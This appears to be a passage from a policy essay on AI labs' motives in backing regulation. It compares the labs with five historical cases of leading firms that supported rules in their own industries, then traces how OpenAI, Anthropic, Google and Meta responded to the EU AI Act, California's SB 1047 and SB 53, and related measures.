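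A government that passed a one-lab rule to test the lab's sincerity could easily end up with a bad law. A rule should aim to reduce danger, which usually means covering every lab that could cause it. An industry-wide rule is therefore usually the better policy, even though a lab's support for it reveals less about the lab's sincerity.

Spending money to get the industry-wide rule passed could reveal more about a lab's motives than endorsing it. In the table, the profit-motivated lab would pay up to $10 million and the safety-motivated lab up to $110 million, so only the safety-motivated lab would spend $50 million. With real labs, an observer would first have to estimate the rule's commercial value to the lab, because a profit-motivated lab might also spend $50 million if it expected the rule to remove a major competitor.

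Williams and Freund apply similar reasoning to Anthropic. They accept that no lab can solve the problem alone, but conclude that Anthropic should therefore push harder for strong regulation. In March 2026 they judged that its efforts fell short of what its own reasoning called for. They also regret the loss of the commitment to pause, because an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act.

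The commitment was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic loosen its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Some people still lost trust in the company's promises when it dropped the commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thought it better to break a commitment openly than silently.

Anthropic now makes some promises that depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can. These conditions help Anthropic avoid handing the lead to a less careful lab. But the promises require no sacrifice until their conditions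 are met, and Anthropic judges whether they have been. Keeping the promise about its own lead would be especially strong evidence of sincerity, because the company would be giving up sales when it had an unusually good chance to make them.

A lab can also ask for an industry-wide law and take a smaller step alone in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) called the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. Waiting longer alone would be stronger evidence that a lab is sincere, but it might also put the lab further behind its competitors.

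That trade-off is less severe if restraint persuades others to hold back too. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China responded by slowing down, the pause would be good policy as well as a signal of seriousness. If China kept going, the United States would lose part of its lead, which is why Lifland would resume development if negotiations failed.

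### Sincere and self-interested at once

Real labs usually have mixed motives. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. Its founders, employees and shareholders presumably weigh those two aims differently.

One can allow for this by giving each lab a weight w, from 0 for a lab that cares only about profit to 1 for the safety-motivated lab in the table. The lab backs the one-lab rule if

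60w − 40 > 0,

which means that w must be above two-thirds. For the industry-wide rule, the condition is 100w + 10 > 0, which every lab meets. Backing the one-lab rule thus reveals a minimum: the lab would give up at least $40 million to reduce the danger. It could still care a great deal about money, be wrong about the danger, or change its priorities under new leaders.

Sincere and commercial motives are hardest to tell apart when a lab believes its own success makes AI safer. Amodei argues that a leading company has more power to pull others towards better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. A lab that believes its success makes AI safer has a sincere reason to protect its market position, and may refuse a costly limit just as a lab motivated by profit would.

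A lab's choices are most informative when it gives up some of its lead. Amodei says that Anthropic has done this many times. For example, it held back its Claude model before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a decision that Amodei said lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*). Anthropic alone bore that loss, so the decision is better evidence of sincerity than an endorsement would be. But the strength of that evidence depends on what Anthropic expected to lose at the time, and before ChatGPT few people knew how large the chatbot market would become.

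## What happened when leading firms in other industries backed regulation?

An AI lab's motives are hard to judge while legislatures are still considering the bills it backs. Older cases are easier to study because the laws have had time to take effect and some of the companies' private papers have become public. In five American cases, leading firms backed regulation of their own industry. The results ranged from forty years without a new major airline to a recovering ozone layer.

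### The Chicago meatpackers

In 1963 the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the big Chicago meatpackers already sold safe meat, and that they lobbied for the 1906 Meat Inspection Act and an 1891 forerunner to create a cartel that the government would enforce against their small competitors. In the more familiar account, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* horrified readers with its description of Chicago slaughterhouses, and President Theodore Roosevelt pushed Congress to order federal inspection.

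Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, agrees that the packers profited but thinks Kolko misread how they came to profit. The packers first wanted inspection to win back foreign customers. European countries had banned American pork as diseased, and American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million in 1882. The 1891 act gave the packers a government seal of quality at taxpayers' expense. Most of the inspectors went to the larger firms, which could then charge slightly more for their meat. But inspectors also condemned diseased animals, and the packers bore that loss while uninspected competitors did not.

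In 1906 the meatpackers worked with allies in the House of Representatives to rewrite a bill that would have made them pay for inspection. Thomas Wilson, who spoke for them at the hearings, accepted any number of inspectors "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also wanted Congress to bring smaller firms under inspection, complaining that they "have no losses for condemnation". The final act granted both requests. It also gave the Department of Agriculture power to set sanitary standards, which the meatpackers could meet more easily than firms with older plants.

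The number of packers selling across state lines then fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910. Small firms had to rebuild their plants and buy separate machinery for different products. The department could also refuse to send an inspector to a firm it considered too small, which would end that firm's interstate trade. The Chicago packers' share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919, then fell to 58% by 1929 as refrigerated trucks and grocery chains helped their competitors.

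These figures suggest that the law hurt small interstate packers, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A packer that stopped selling across state lines could have kept selling locally, so the fall to 300 is not a count of closures. The First World War also multiplied European demand for American meat just before the 1919 peak. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1992) describes how cheap refrigerated beef from Chicago was already displacing small slaughterhouses before 1906.

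Libecap also reads the politics differently from Kolko. The 1891 act partly reflected widespread fear of the Chicago packers among local slaughterhouses and farmers, so it was not written for the packers alone. The Pure Food and Drugs Act, which Congress passed the same year as the 1906 meat act, is another reason for caution. Law and Libecap (2004), in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, found that the interests behind it could not shape the agency that enforced it and did not benefit as they had expected.

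Historians also dispute how much the public gained. Newman, a fellow of the free-market Mises Institute, concedes that federal regulation improved the quality of meat and that a later federal campaign reduced tuberculosis in cattle. But he argues that cooking already made most diseased meat safe, and he cites an industry estimate that the act raised meat prices by about a quarter, a figure the industry had reason to exaggerate. Other historians, including Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, regard the act as a genuine public-health measure.

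### The airlines and the Civil Aeronautics Board

Unlike the packers, the airlines got the government to directly control who could compete with them. Established airlines lobbied for federal regulation of routes and fares in the 1930s, hoping to stop rivals from undercutting them. Congress passed the law they wanted in 1938. A Senate subcommittee later described the period as one when "competition was looked upon with suspicion and disfavor" (Library of Congress (2022)).

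Under the 1938 law, an airline needed permission to fly a route between states, and the Civil Aeronautics Board soon took over these decisions. The 16 airlines already flying the main routes kept them automatically. This is called grandfathering, which lets existing firms or products skip the test that newcomers face. Over nearly four decades, the board refused almost a hundred petitions for new service. By 1978, six of the original 16 had disappeared and no new airline had joined them on the main routes, according to FindLaw. The ten remaining airlines had 90% of the market.

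Passengers paid for this protection through higher fares. Jordan (1975) concluded in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that regulation let airlines charge as much as 50 to 100% more than they would have without it. In 1975 the board tried letting charter airlines compete with the regulated ones and allowed American Airlines to discount fares by up to 45%. Congress considered the trial a success and deregulated the industry in 1978.

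The board's defenders argued that profits on busy routes paid for flights to small towns, a benefit that a comparison of fares leaves out. It is also unclear how much the large airlines depended on the board by the end. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Deregulation and Its Consequences* recounts that People Express entered the market after deregulation but stopped operating in 1986 because of competition from the big carriers. One failed airline doesn't prove much, but it suggests that large firms can beat a newcomer without a regulator's help.

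The board's control over which airlines could enter the market did little to prevent crashes, the public harm most people associate with aircraft. A separate body, now called the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated safety from 1958 and continued to do so after deregulation, so Congress could open the market without giving up safety checks. Amodei's proposed AI regulator would resemble this safety agency, which certifies that aircraft are fit to fly, more than the board, which decided whether the country needed another airline.

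### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, widely in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol cans. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, resisted restrictions for more than a decade. According to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), it also spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped when the threat of regulation faded.

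DuPont changed its position in September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. It publicly supported an international agreement to limit worldwide emissions, but it did not ask for a ban and said it saw no immediate hazard from current emissions. It said producers could be selling substitutes in volume in roughly five years if they had an incentive to make them.

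DuPont got a stricter rule than it had requested. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs. That year DuPont was still telling Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*. In March 1988 a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Governments agreed in 1990 to a full phase-out by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995.

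Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's economic interests, along with the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules, helped shape the treaty. CFCs had become a cheap commodity that earned DuPont little. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, but they required hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which only a few large companies could afford. Customers would not pay those prices while CFCs remained available, so the new market depended on government intervention.

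In a reply published by Grist (2011), Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, rejected the rumour that DuPont already had a secret substitute and used the treaty against its European rivals. He said the American producers "screamed bloody murder" about the proposed cuts because they had no proven alternatives. The crucial breakthroughs, he said, came after the treaty, from research prompted by the threat of regulation. Parson traces the rumour to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor. He probably meant an article Maxwell co-wrote in the same journal that year.

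DuPont did have a head start. In 1980 it had patented a process for making the leading CFC alternative, according to Dialogue Earth. But a company with a patent may still need years to test the product, build factories and bring down the price. Maxwell and Briscoe's later article is closer to Parson's account than the rumour is, because it describes DuPont's progress by 1986 as limited. Most plausibly, DuPont had no substitute ready but expected to develop one faster than most competitors.

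Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they could not compete in the new markets. Even so, DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some substitutes, which also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical.

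This case had the clearest public gain of the five. The ozone layer is healing, and *DuPont's Choice* (INSEAD, 2026) says the company's 1988 decision contributed to the recovery. The profit motive and the losses of small producers did not make the treaty a bad one.

### Mattel and toy testing

Before 2008, American law did not require makers of children's products to have them tested by outside laboratories. A series of recalls then revealed lead in Chinese-made toys, and six of those recalls involved Mattel, one of the largest toymakers. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 limited lead in children's products and required companies to have the products tested at laboratories that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had approved.

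Mattel spent $1 million lobbying for a provision that let it use its own laboratories, according to Reason's *Plastic Politics*, and in August 2009 it won approval for laboratories in Mexico, China, Malaysia, Indonesia and California. Under the law, these are "firewalled" laboratories, meaning that the manufacturer owns them but must have safeguards against pressuring their staff. A product-safety director at Consumers Union compared the arrangement to "the fox guarding the henhouse" (San Mateo Daily Journal).

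Small toymakers had no laboratories of their own and had to pay hundreds or even thousands of dollars to test each type of toy. This fixed cost was hardest on companies with few sales. The firewalled laboratories could add to Mattel's cost advantage by letting it avoid outside fees. Mattel may have wanted only to save that money, not to harm smaller firms.

Regulators later reduced the burden. CPSC's *Initial Testing* describes the current limited exemptions for some small-batch manufacturers and for materials known not to contain lead or certain other toxic substances. It is still unclear how much the law shifted sales from small toymakers to large ones.

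Most approved laboratories today are independent of manufacturers. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, counted 702 in September 2025: 606 independent, 59 government-owned and 37 firewalled. These counts do not measure how many toys each kind tests.

Independent ownership has not guaranteed honest results either. In 2022 the regulator withdrew its approval from two independent laboratories. One had issued false test reports, and the other had fraudulently put a different laboratory's address and emblem on hundreds of reports. Outside laboratories depend on fees from manufacturers, so they too may have a reason to please them. Yet GAO found that the regulator analysed past safety violations only when it assessed firewalled laboratories, not independent or government ones.

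The effect on children's health is also uncertain. The law limits lead in paint on children's products to 90 parts per million, but products containing lead still enter the country. The law also requires the regulator to review its lead limits at least every five years. GAO found that the regulator had never done so, and officials blamed limited resources.

### Philip Morris and the Tobacco Control Act

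Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, supported regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for years before Congress passed the Tobacco Control Act in 2009. Its public reasons included the lack of national manufacturing standards and unfair competition from counterfeit cigarettes, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*.

Lawsuits later made many of the company's internal documents public. Researchers who studied them concluded that its support for regulation was part of a campaign to appear socially responsible. The company worked closely with legislators and ran polls that offered a choice between two extremes, which made the public appear to support its position (UCSF (2005)).

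*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) describes Project Sunrise, an 11-year plan that Philip Morris began in 1996 to restore its reputation and keep its political influence. It also quotes a 1998 internal legal document that proposed giving the government the job of informing smokers about the risks. Glantz and colleagues suggest this would have helped move legal responsibility away from the company. They are critics of the industry, but they rely on the company's own documents.

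The law gave health campaigners much of what they wanted. It let the FDA set product standards and gave states back the power to restrict cigarette advertising. It also banned many flavourings and required large graphic warnings. But the ban left out menthol, and the FDA could neither ban cigarettes nor require companies to remove all the nicotine from them. States lost the power to set most of their own product standards.

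The law also let any product on sale by 15 February 2007 stay on the market without approval, while most later products needed it. Anyone launching a new cigarette therefore faced a review that Marlboro, Philip Morris's main brand, did not. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped Philip Morris, because it was the market leader and regulation tends to preserve the status quo, though this is only a prediction about market share.

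The health groups that accepted the compromise believed they could not win FDA authority without it. Glantz and colleagues reply that the groups had negotiated the main terms years earlier, and could have asked for more after the 2008 election brought in a president more favourable to public health. They also point to an earlier compromise, a 1965 law that put health warnings on cigarette packets but stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising. The companies then used the warnings as a defence in court.

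The new law's warnings took even longer to arrive. A court struck down the first graphic designs in 2012. The FDA issued new ones in 2020, but lawsuits by cigarette companies were still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. Smoking continued to decline after 2009, but it had been declining for decades, so the trend alone is weak evidence of the law's effect.

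### What separated public protection from protection of the firms

The table compares how the five rules worked and what followed.

| Case | Control of entry | Existing firms or products | Who tested or checked | Entry and market share | Public harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meatpackers, 1906 | Department could refuse an inspector | No exemption from inspection | Federal inspectors | Interstate packers fell from 923 to 300 by 1910; big packers' share rose, then fell | Better meat; size of the benefit disputed |
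| Airlines, 1938–78 | Board could refuse a route | 16 airlines kept their routes | Separate safety agency from 1958 | No new major airline; ten had 90% by 1978 | Higher fares; little added safety |
| DuPont, 1986–88 | No approval needed to enter | Main product phased out | Governments limited total production | Small producers lost out | Ozone layer healing |
| Mattel, 2008 | Open to anyone who met the testing rules | Firms could use their own approved laboratories | Independent, government and firewalled laboratories | Higher costs for small makers; effect on shares unclear | Lead limits in force, but never reviewed |
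| Philip Morris, 2009 | New products needed approval | Products on sale by February 2007 exempt | FDA | Existing brands protected; effect on shares unclear | Stronger FDA powers; graphic warnings delayed |

Established firms were most protected where regulators controlled entry. The airline board could refuse a newcomer because it thought the market had enough airlines, whereas a toymaker whose toys passed the required tests could sell them. But officials can also restrict entry without formal licensing. When the Department of Agriculture denied a small packer an inspector, the packer lost its interstate business. An inspection requirement can therefore keep firms out if the government does not supply enough inspectors.

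Grandfathering made matters worse for newcomers, and in tobacco it also worked against the purpose of the law. A review of new products can protect the public only from new dangers, and the cigarettes already on sale were the main danger. The ozone treaty, by contrast, restricted the products that were already doing the damage, including DuPont's.

No single choice of tester ensured good results. Taxpayer-funded inspectors spared small packers a fee, but the department decided which firms got inspectors. Independent toy laboratories could be dishonest, and manufacturers' laboratories had a conflict of interest. In both the toy and meat cases, results also depended on who supervised the testers and whether every firm could get a test. CFC limits were easier for governments to check because counting tonnes of a chemical is much simpler than judging whether a complicated product is safe.

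A company's readiness for a new rule could help the public or only the company. DuPont expected to sell a less harmful replacement for CFCs, so it could profit from a rule that removed the harm. Mattel's own laboratories made compliance cheaper for the company but did not in themselves make toys safer. Philip Morris still depended on cigarettes, and the law it supported kept them on sale.

The ozone rules also became stricter as the science improved, partly against DuPont's wishes. This let governments correct a first agreement that was too weak. But Falkner cautions that governments relied heavily on the chemical companies to tell them what was technically possible, and never seriously considered running their own research programmes to find substitutes. The companies therefore still influenced how quickly the rules could tighten.

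### What five chosen cases cannot show

These five laws are not a random sample. They are well known partly because a leading firm's support for them looked suspicious or surprising, and historians write less about safety rules that worked without controversy. The share of the five that favoured large firms therefore can't be used as the probability that an AI law will do so.

These cases also leave out rules that industry opposed. Tobacco companies fought hard against the smoking ban on American flights, which Congress extended in stages from 1988 to 2000. Glantz and colleagues call it the one unequivocal public-health victory over tobacco in Congress. Industry support would be a warning sign if the rules industry opposes usually protect the public better, but showing that they do would require a proper sample of both kinds of rule.

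It is also unclear what would have happened in these cases without each law. For example, refrigeration and a world war changed the meat industry during the same years as federal inspection. Studies of recent laws, such as Europe's privacy law, can use more detailed data about firms before and after a rule took effect.

Most of the companies had little choice about whether to be regulated. The packers, DuPont and Mattel acted after a scandal or an alarming discovery, and Philip Morris faced lawsuits and public hostility. They may have backed the rule they preferred once they expected some rule to pass, in which case their support is weak evidence of what they would have requested otherwise.

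Finally, the harms in the meat, ozone, toy and tobacco cases were already visible when Congress or the treaty's negotiators acted. Inspectors could find diseased animals, and scientists could measure the ozone layer. Much of the argument for regulating frontier AI concerns disasters that have not happened, so officials may find it harder to tell whether a rule is preventing them or only adding costs.

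## What have AI labs said about regulation, and which bills did they back?

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the US Senate for stricter rules than those in later state laws on frontier AI. When California considered SB 1047 a year later, OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic asked for a narrower one. A lab's general calls for regulation therefore don't reliably predict how it will respond to a specific bill, though some of the labs' objections were reasonable.

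### Licences and tests in the Senate

In his May 2023 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Sam Altman asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. Labs would also have to test those models before release, with outside help, and publish the results.

An article in Econlib, a free-market website, described the licensing agency Altman proposed as "Hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". It argued that computing costs already made it hard for new firms to enter the market, and that regulatory capture would make it virtually impossible. This explains how OpenAI could profit from licensing, but the article gives no evidence that Altman proposed it for that reason. Altman's wording also left open how heavy the burden would be, since registering a model might involve little more than filling in a form,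 whereas officials can refuse to grant a licence.

Two months later, Amodei (2023) was more specific in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He said that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release. He warned that the tests could slow AI development substantially, but said this "may be a necessary outcome". He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency specialising in measurement, should oversee them.

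Amodei aimed this regime at new and more powerful models, but he wrote that legislation could require the tests for all models, and he proposed no exemption for small developers. So his 2023 proposal would have restricted Anthropic more than the laws the company later supported, and could also have been harder on small competitors.

### OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels

OpenAI had been lobbying to loosen the EU's AI Act since the year before Altman's testimony. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records of the company's contacts with European officials, obtained through freedom-of-information requests. The Act was to place strict duties, including human oversight, on "high risk" systems. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees told the European Commission they worried the law would treat general-purpose models as high risk by default. OpenAI followed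 up in September with a seven-page paper.

In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT, was not a high-risk system by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked lawmakers to drop an amendment covering AI that generates text or images a person might mistake for human work. It also called its own safety measures "industry-leading" and seemed to suggest that they justified keeping its models out of the high-risk category.

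OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and gave makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's paper may not have been decisive.

Some of OpenAI's requests were reasonable. It wanted to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment, and it doubted that drafting a job description was a high-risk use of AI. OpenAI also pointed to its own safety measures, which was a weaker argument. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now objected that OpenAI boasted about these measures but refused to let lawmakers make them a legal minimum.

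OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request, and that the law had changed a lot since. The paper also came eight months before Altman's testimony, so the company could have changed its mind. But in the same month he asked the Senate to require licences, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the warning.

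### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

SB 1047 forced the labs to take positions on a detailed American bill. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers to write a safety plan and to test their most expensive models for the ability to help with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on infrastructure. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, a threshold no existing model had reached, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. The state senate approved an early version in May by 32 to 1.

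In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would have let the state sue a company for large penalties over a safety plan that fell short of official standards, even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic argued that officials did not yet know which precautions worked and might lock the industry into bad ones.

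Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would decide what went into its safety plan and publish it, and the state would mostly punish companies for lying about their plans or failing to carry them out. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the laptop's maker has no realistic way to stop the attack, but an AI developer can train its model to refuse to help.

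Lawmakers amended the bill in mid-August. Anthropic (2024) judged the result to be about halfway between the original and its own version.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | The bill after the August amendments |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state regulator | Abolished, but some of its powers went to another agency |
| Allow little enforcement before harm occurs | Much narrower, but the attorney general could still seek a court order before any harm |
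| Let the quality of a company's safety plan affect its liability after a catastrophe | Included |
| Treat a modified model as new only if the changes cost $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million threshold |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours | Reporting period still too short for Anthropic |
| Drop identity checks on large customers of cloud-computing companies | Checks kept |
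| Protect fewer kinds of whistleblowing | Still broader than Anthropic wanted |

Most of these requests would have reduced what California could do to Anthropic before a disaster, so they fit better with the idea that industry seeks weaker rules than with the idea that it seeks barriers to entry. The higher threshold for modified models would have spared smaller companies. Anthropic also wanted to delete a clause on uniform prices for computing power and AI models. It argued, fairly, that the clause was unrelated to catastrophic risk, but as a seller of AI models it also had a commercial reason to dislike it.

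By contrast, the request on liability would have made large developers easier to sue. The less likely a lab thinks a catastrophe is, the less it expects liability to cost, so a company that privately thought the danger was negligible could have offered this expecting to pay almost nothing.

In its final letter to Governor Newsom, on 21 August, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain of this. CalMatters (2024) listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, which slightly overstates its position, since Anthropic set out pros and cons in the letter and never asked Newsom to sign. But the letter could still have influenced Newsom, who had taken no public position by mid-August, and it put Anthropic at odds with most of its industry.

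These letters are hard to reconcile with Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony. He had wanted the government to set standards that models must pass, but in 2024 Anthropic argued that companies should decide what their safety plans contain. Amodei had already said in his testimony that the science of testing was in its infancy, but he treated this as a reason to fund research alongside mandatory tests. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that Anthropic thought transparency was the right approach in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take. That explanation fits the 2024 letters much better than it fits his 2023 testimony.

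The argument that the science was immature was still a good one. Anthropic's leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy, and applying it to a product launch for the first time "uncovered many ambiguities". House Science Committee Democrats, who, unlike the labs, were not selling AI models, also wrote that the standards and evaluations SB 1047 depended on were "significantly underdeveloped".

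### The companies that opposed SB 1047

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models because they affect national security. Federal agencies know more than a state does about biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI feared that states would compete with those agencies for the few available experts. It also warned that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California.

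Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to state agencies enforcing the safety plans but did not say what was wrong with the plans themselves.

The point about expertise has merit, but it is a stronger argument for passing a federal law than for having no law in the meantime. Anthropic also preferred federal rules in theory, but it doubted that Congress would act in time and suggested that California could borrow federal guidance. In its letter, OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. By its description, one backed the government's AI Safety Institute, another widened researchers' access to computing, and the third paid for AI education. None of those measures would have required OpenAI to get a licence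 or pass a test, the requirements Altman had told the Senate to consider.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. The article also counts Microsoft, which sent lawmakers a long letter, among the opponents. The companies wrote at length about testing and compliance costs but said little about the bill's protection for whistleblowers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had accused the company of breaking its own safety procedures, supported the bill partly because of that protection.

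Meta's objection was more specific than Google's. Meta releases the parameters of its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times, and it argued that developers would stop releasing parameters if the law could hold them responsible for everything others did with their models. This concern matched Meta's interests, but it was also legitimate, since a developer cannot withdraw an open model after finding a fault.

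Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. Newsom vetoed it, and by 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese even without the law. The law might have sped this up.

Other claims were exaggerated. More than 130 startup founders signed a letter, circulated by the incubator Y Combinator, saying that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Wiener disputed this. The bill's perjury provision would have applied to lying to the state about a model's design or tests, not to failing to foresee misuse.

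The August amendments did not win over the organised opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. OpenAI, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on it, according to Ghaffary (2024). The senate passed the final version by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), so opposition had grown since May but was still far from a majority. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

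### From the moratorium to the transparency laws

In 2025 the dispute moved to whether states should regulate AI at all. Axios reported that the White House defended the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules by arguing that fifty sets of rules would cause chaos. Anthropic had made a milder version of this complaint, preferring one federal standard to a patchwork, but it opposed the moratorium, which would have removed state rules without guaranteeing federal ones.

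After the moratorium failed, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety bill, which dropped most of what the labs had disliked about SB 1047. Companies would write their own safety plans, as Anthropic had proposed in 2024, and would have 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had requested.

SB 53 also lacked the stronger incentives Anthropic had called essential. In its letter to Newsom the year before, the company wrote that transparency alone would let labs "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval, so it also wanted incentives such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 can fine a company for breaking its published commitments, but this gives a company some reason to commit to less. Anthropic called the bill a strong foundation and asked that regulators be able to update the rules. In 2024 it had suggested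 letting officials only raise the size threshold, which would cover fewer models, so by this measure it had become more willing to accept stricter rules later.

Anthropic endorsed the bill late in the process, three days after the final Assembly amendments, which a California Legislature analysis dates to 5 September 2025. The legislature passed it soon afterwards. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying* points out that the bill followed the advice of a working group Newsom had convened, which gave him a reason to sign this time. But he had vetoed the previous bill after it passed comfortably, so Anthropic could not have been sure he would sign this one.

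Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. This is the company's own account, and he wrote it after the legislatures had acted. In the same essay he says of transparency laws and similar measures, "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

By 2026, Amodei wanted binding rules again. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. He says the risks had become undeniable, mainly because Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, had proved so capable at hacking. New evidence is a good reason to change one's mind, but Anthropic was also much larger in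 2026 than in 2024 and could more easily afford the tests.

The table sets out the positions described above. A company that is missing from a measure may still have taken a position on it.

| Measure | Company | Position | Was the outcome clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | OpenAI | Sought lighter duties for general-purpose models, June and September 2022 | No |
| EU AI Act | Google, Microsoft | Wanted the strictest duties to fall on businesses applying AI to high-risk uses, before June 2023 | No |
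| SB 1047 | Anthropic | Support if amended, July 2024; benefits "likely outweigh" costs, August 2024 | No |
| SB 1047 | OpenAI | Opposed, August 2024 | No |
| SB 1047 | Google, Meta | Opposed, by mid-August 2024 | No |
| SB 1047 | Microsoft | Sent a letter; reported as an opponent, by mid-August 2024 | No |
| Federal moratorium | Anthropic | Opposed, 2025 | No |
| SB 53 | Anthropic | Endorsed, September 2025 | Partly: final text settled, votes and signature still to come |
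| RAISE Act | Anthropic | Backed, 2025, by Amodei's account | Exact date uncertain |
| SB 315 | Anthropic | Backed, by early 2026, by Amodei's account | Exact date uncertain |

Anthropic was the only one of the five to support SB 1047, and its support was qualified. Since then, it has backed transparency laws that place a fairly small burden on it, and has asked for stricter rules that no legislature has passed.

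### Campaign money

People on both sides have also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants one national framework instead of differing state laws, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Brockman was giving his own money, so the donation doesn't prove OpenAI's position, but it is in some tension with the company's calls for regulation.

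Anthropic backed the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation alone is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive, because it could also be a good investment. In June, Amodei said Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposals on testing and job losses.

### What commenters tell federal agencies

Companies also try to influence rules by answering federal agencies' requests for public comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence in these comments. One fear is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match, a tactic known as information capture.

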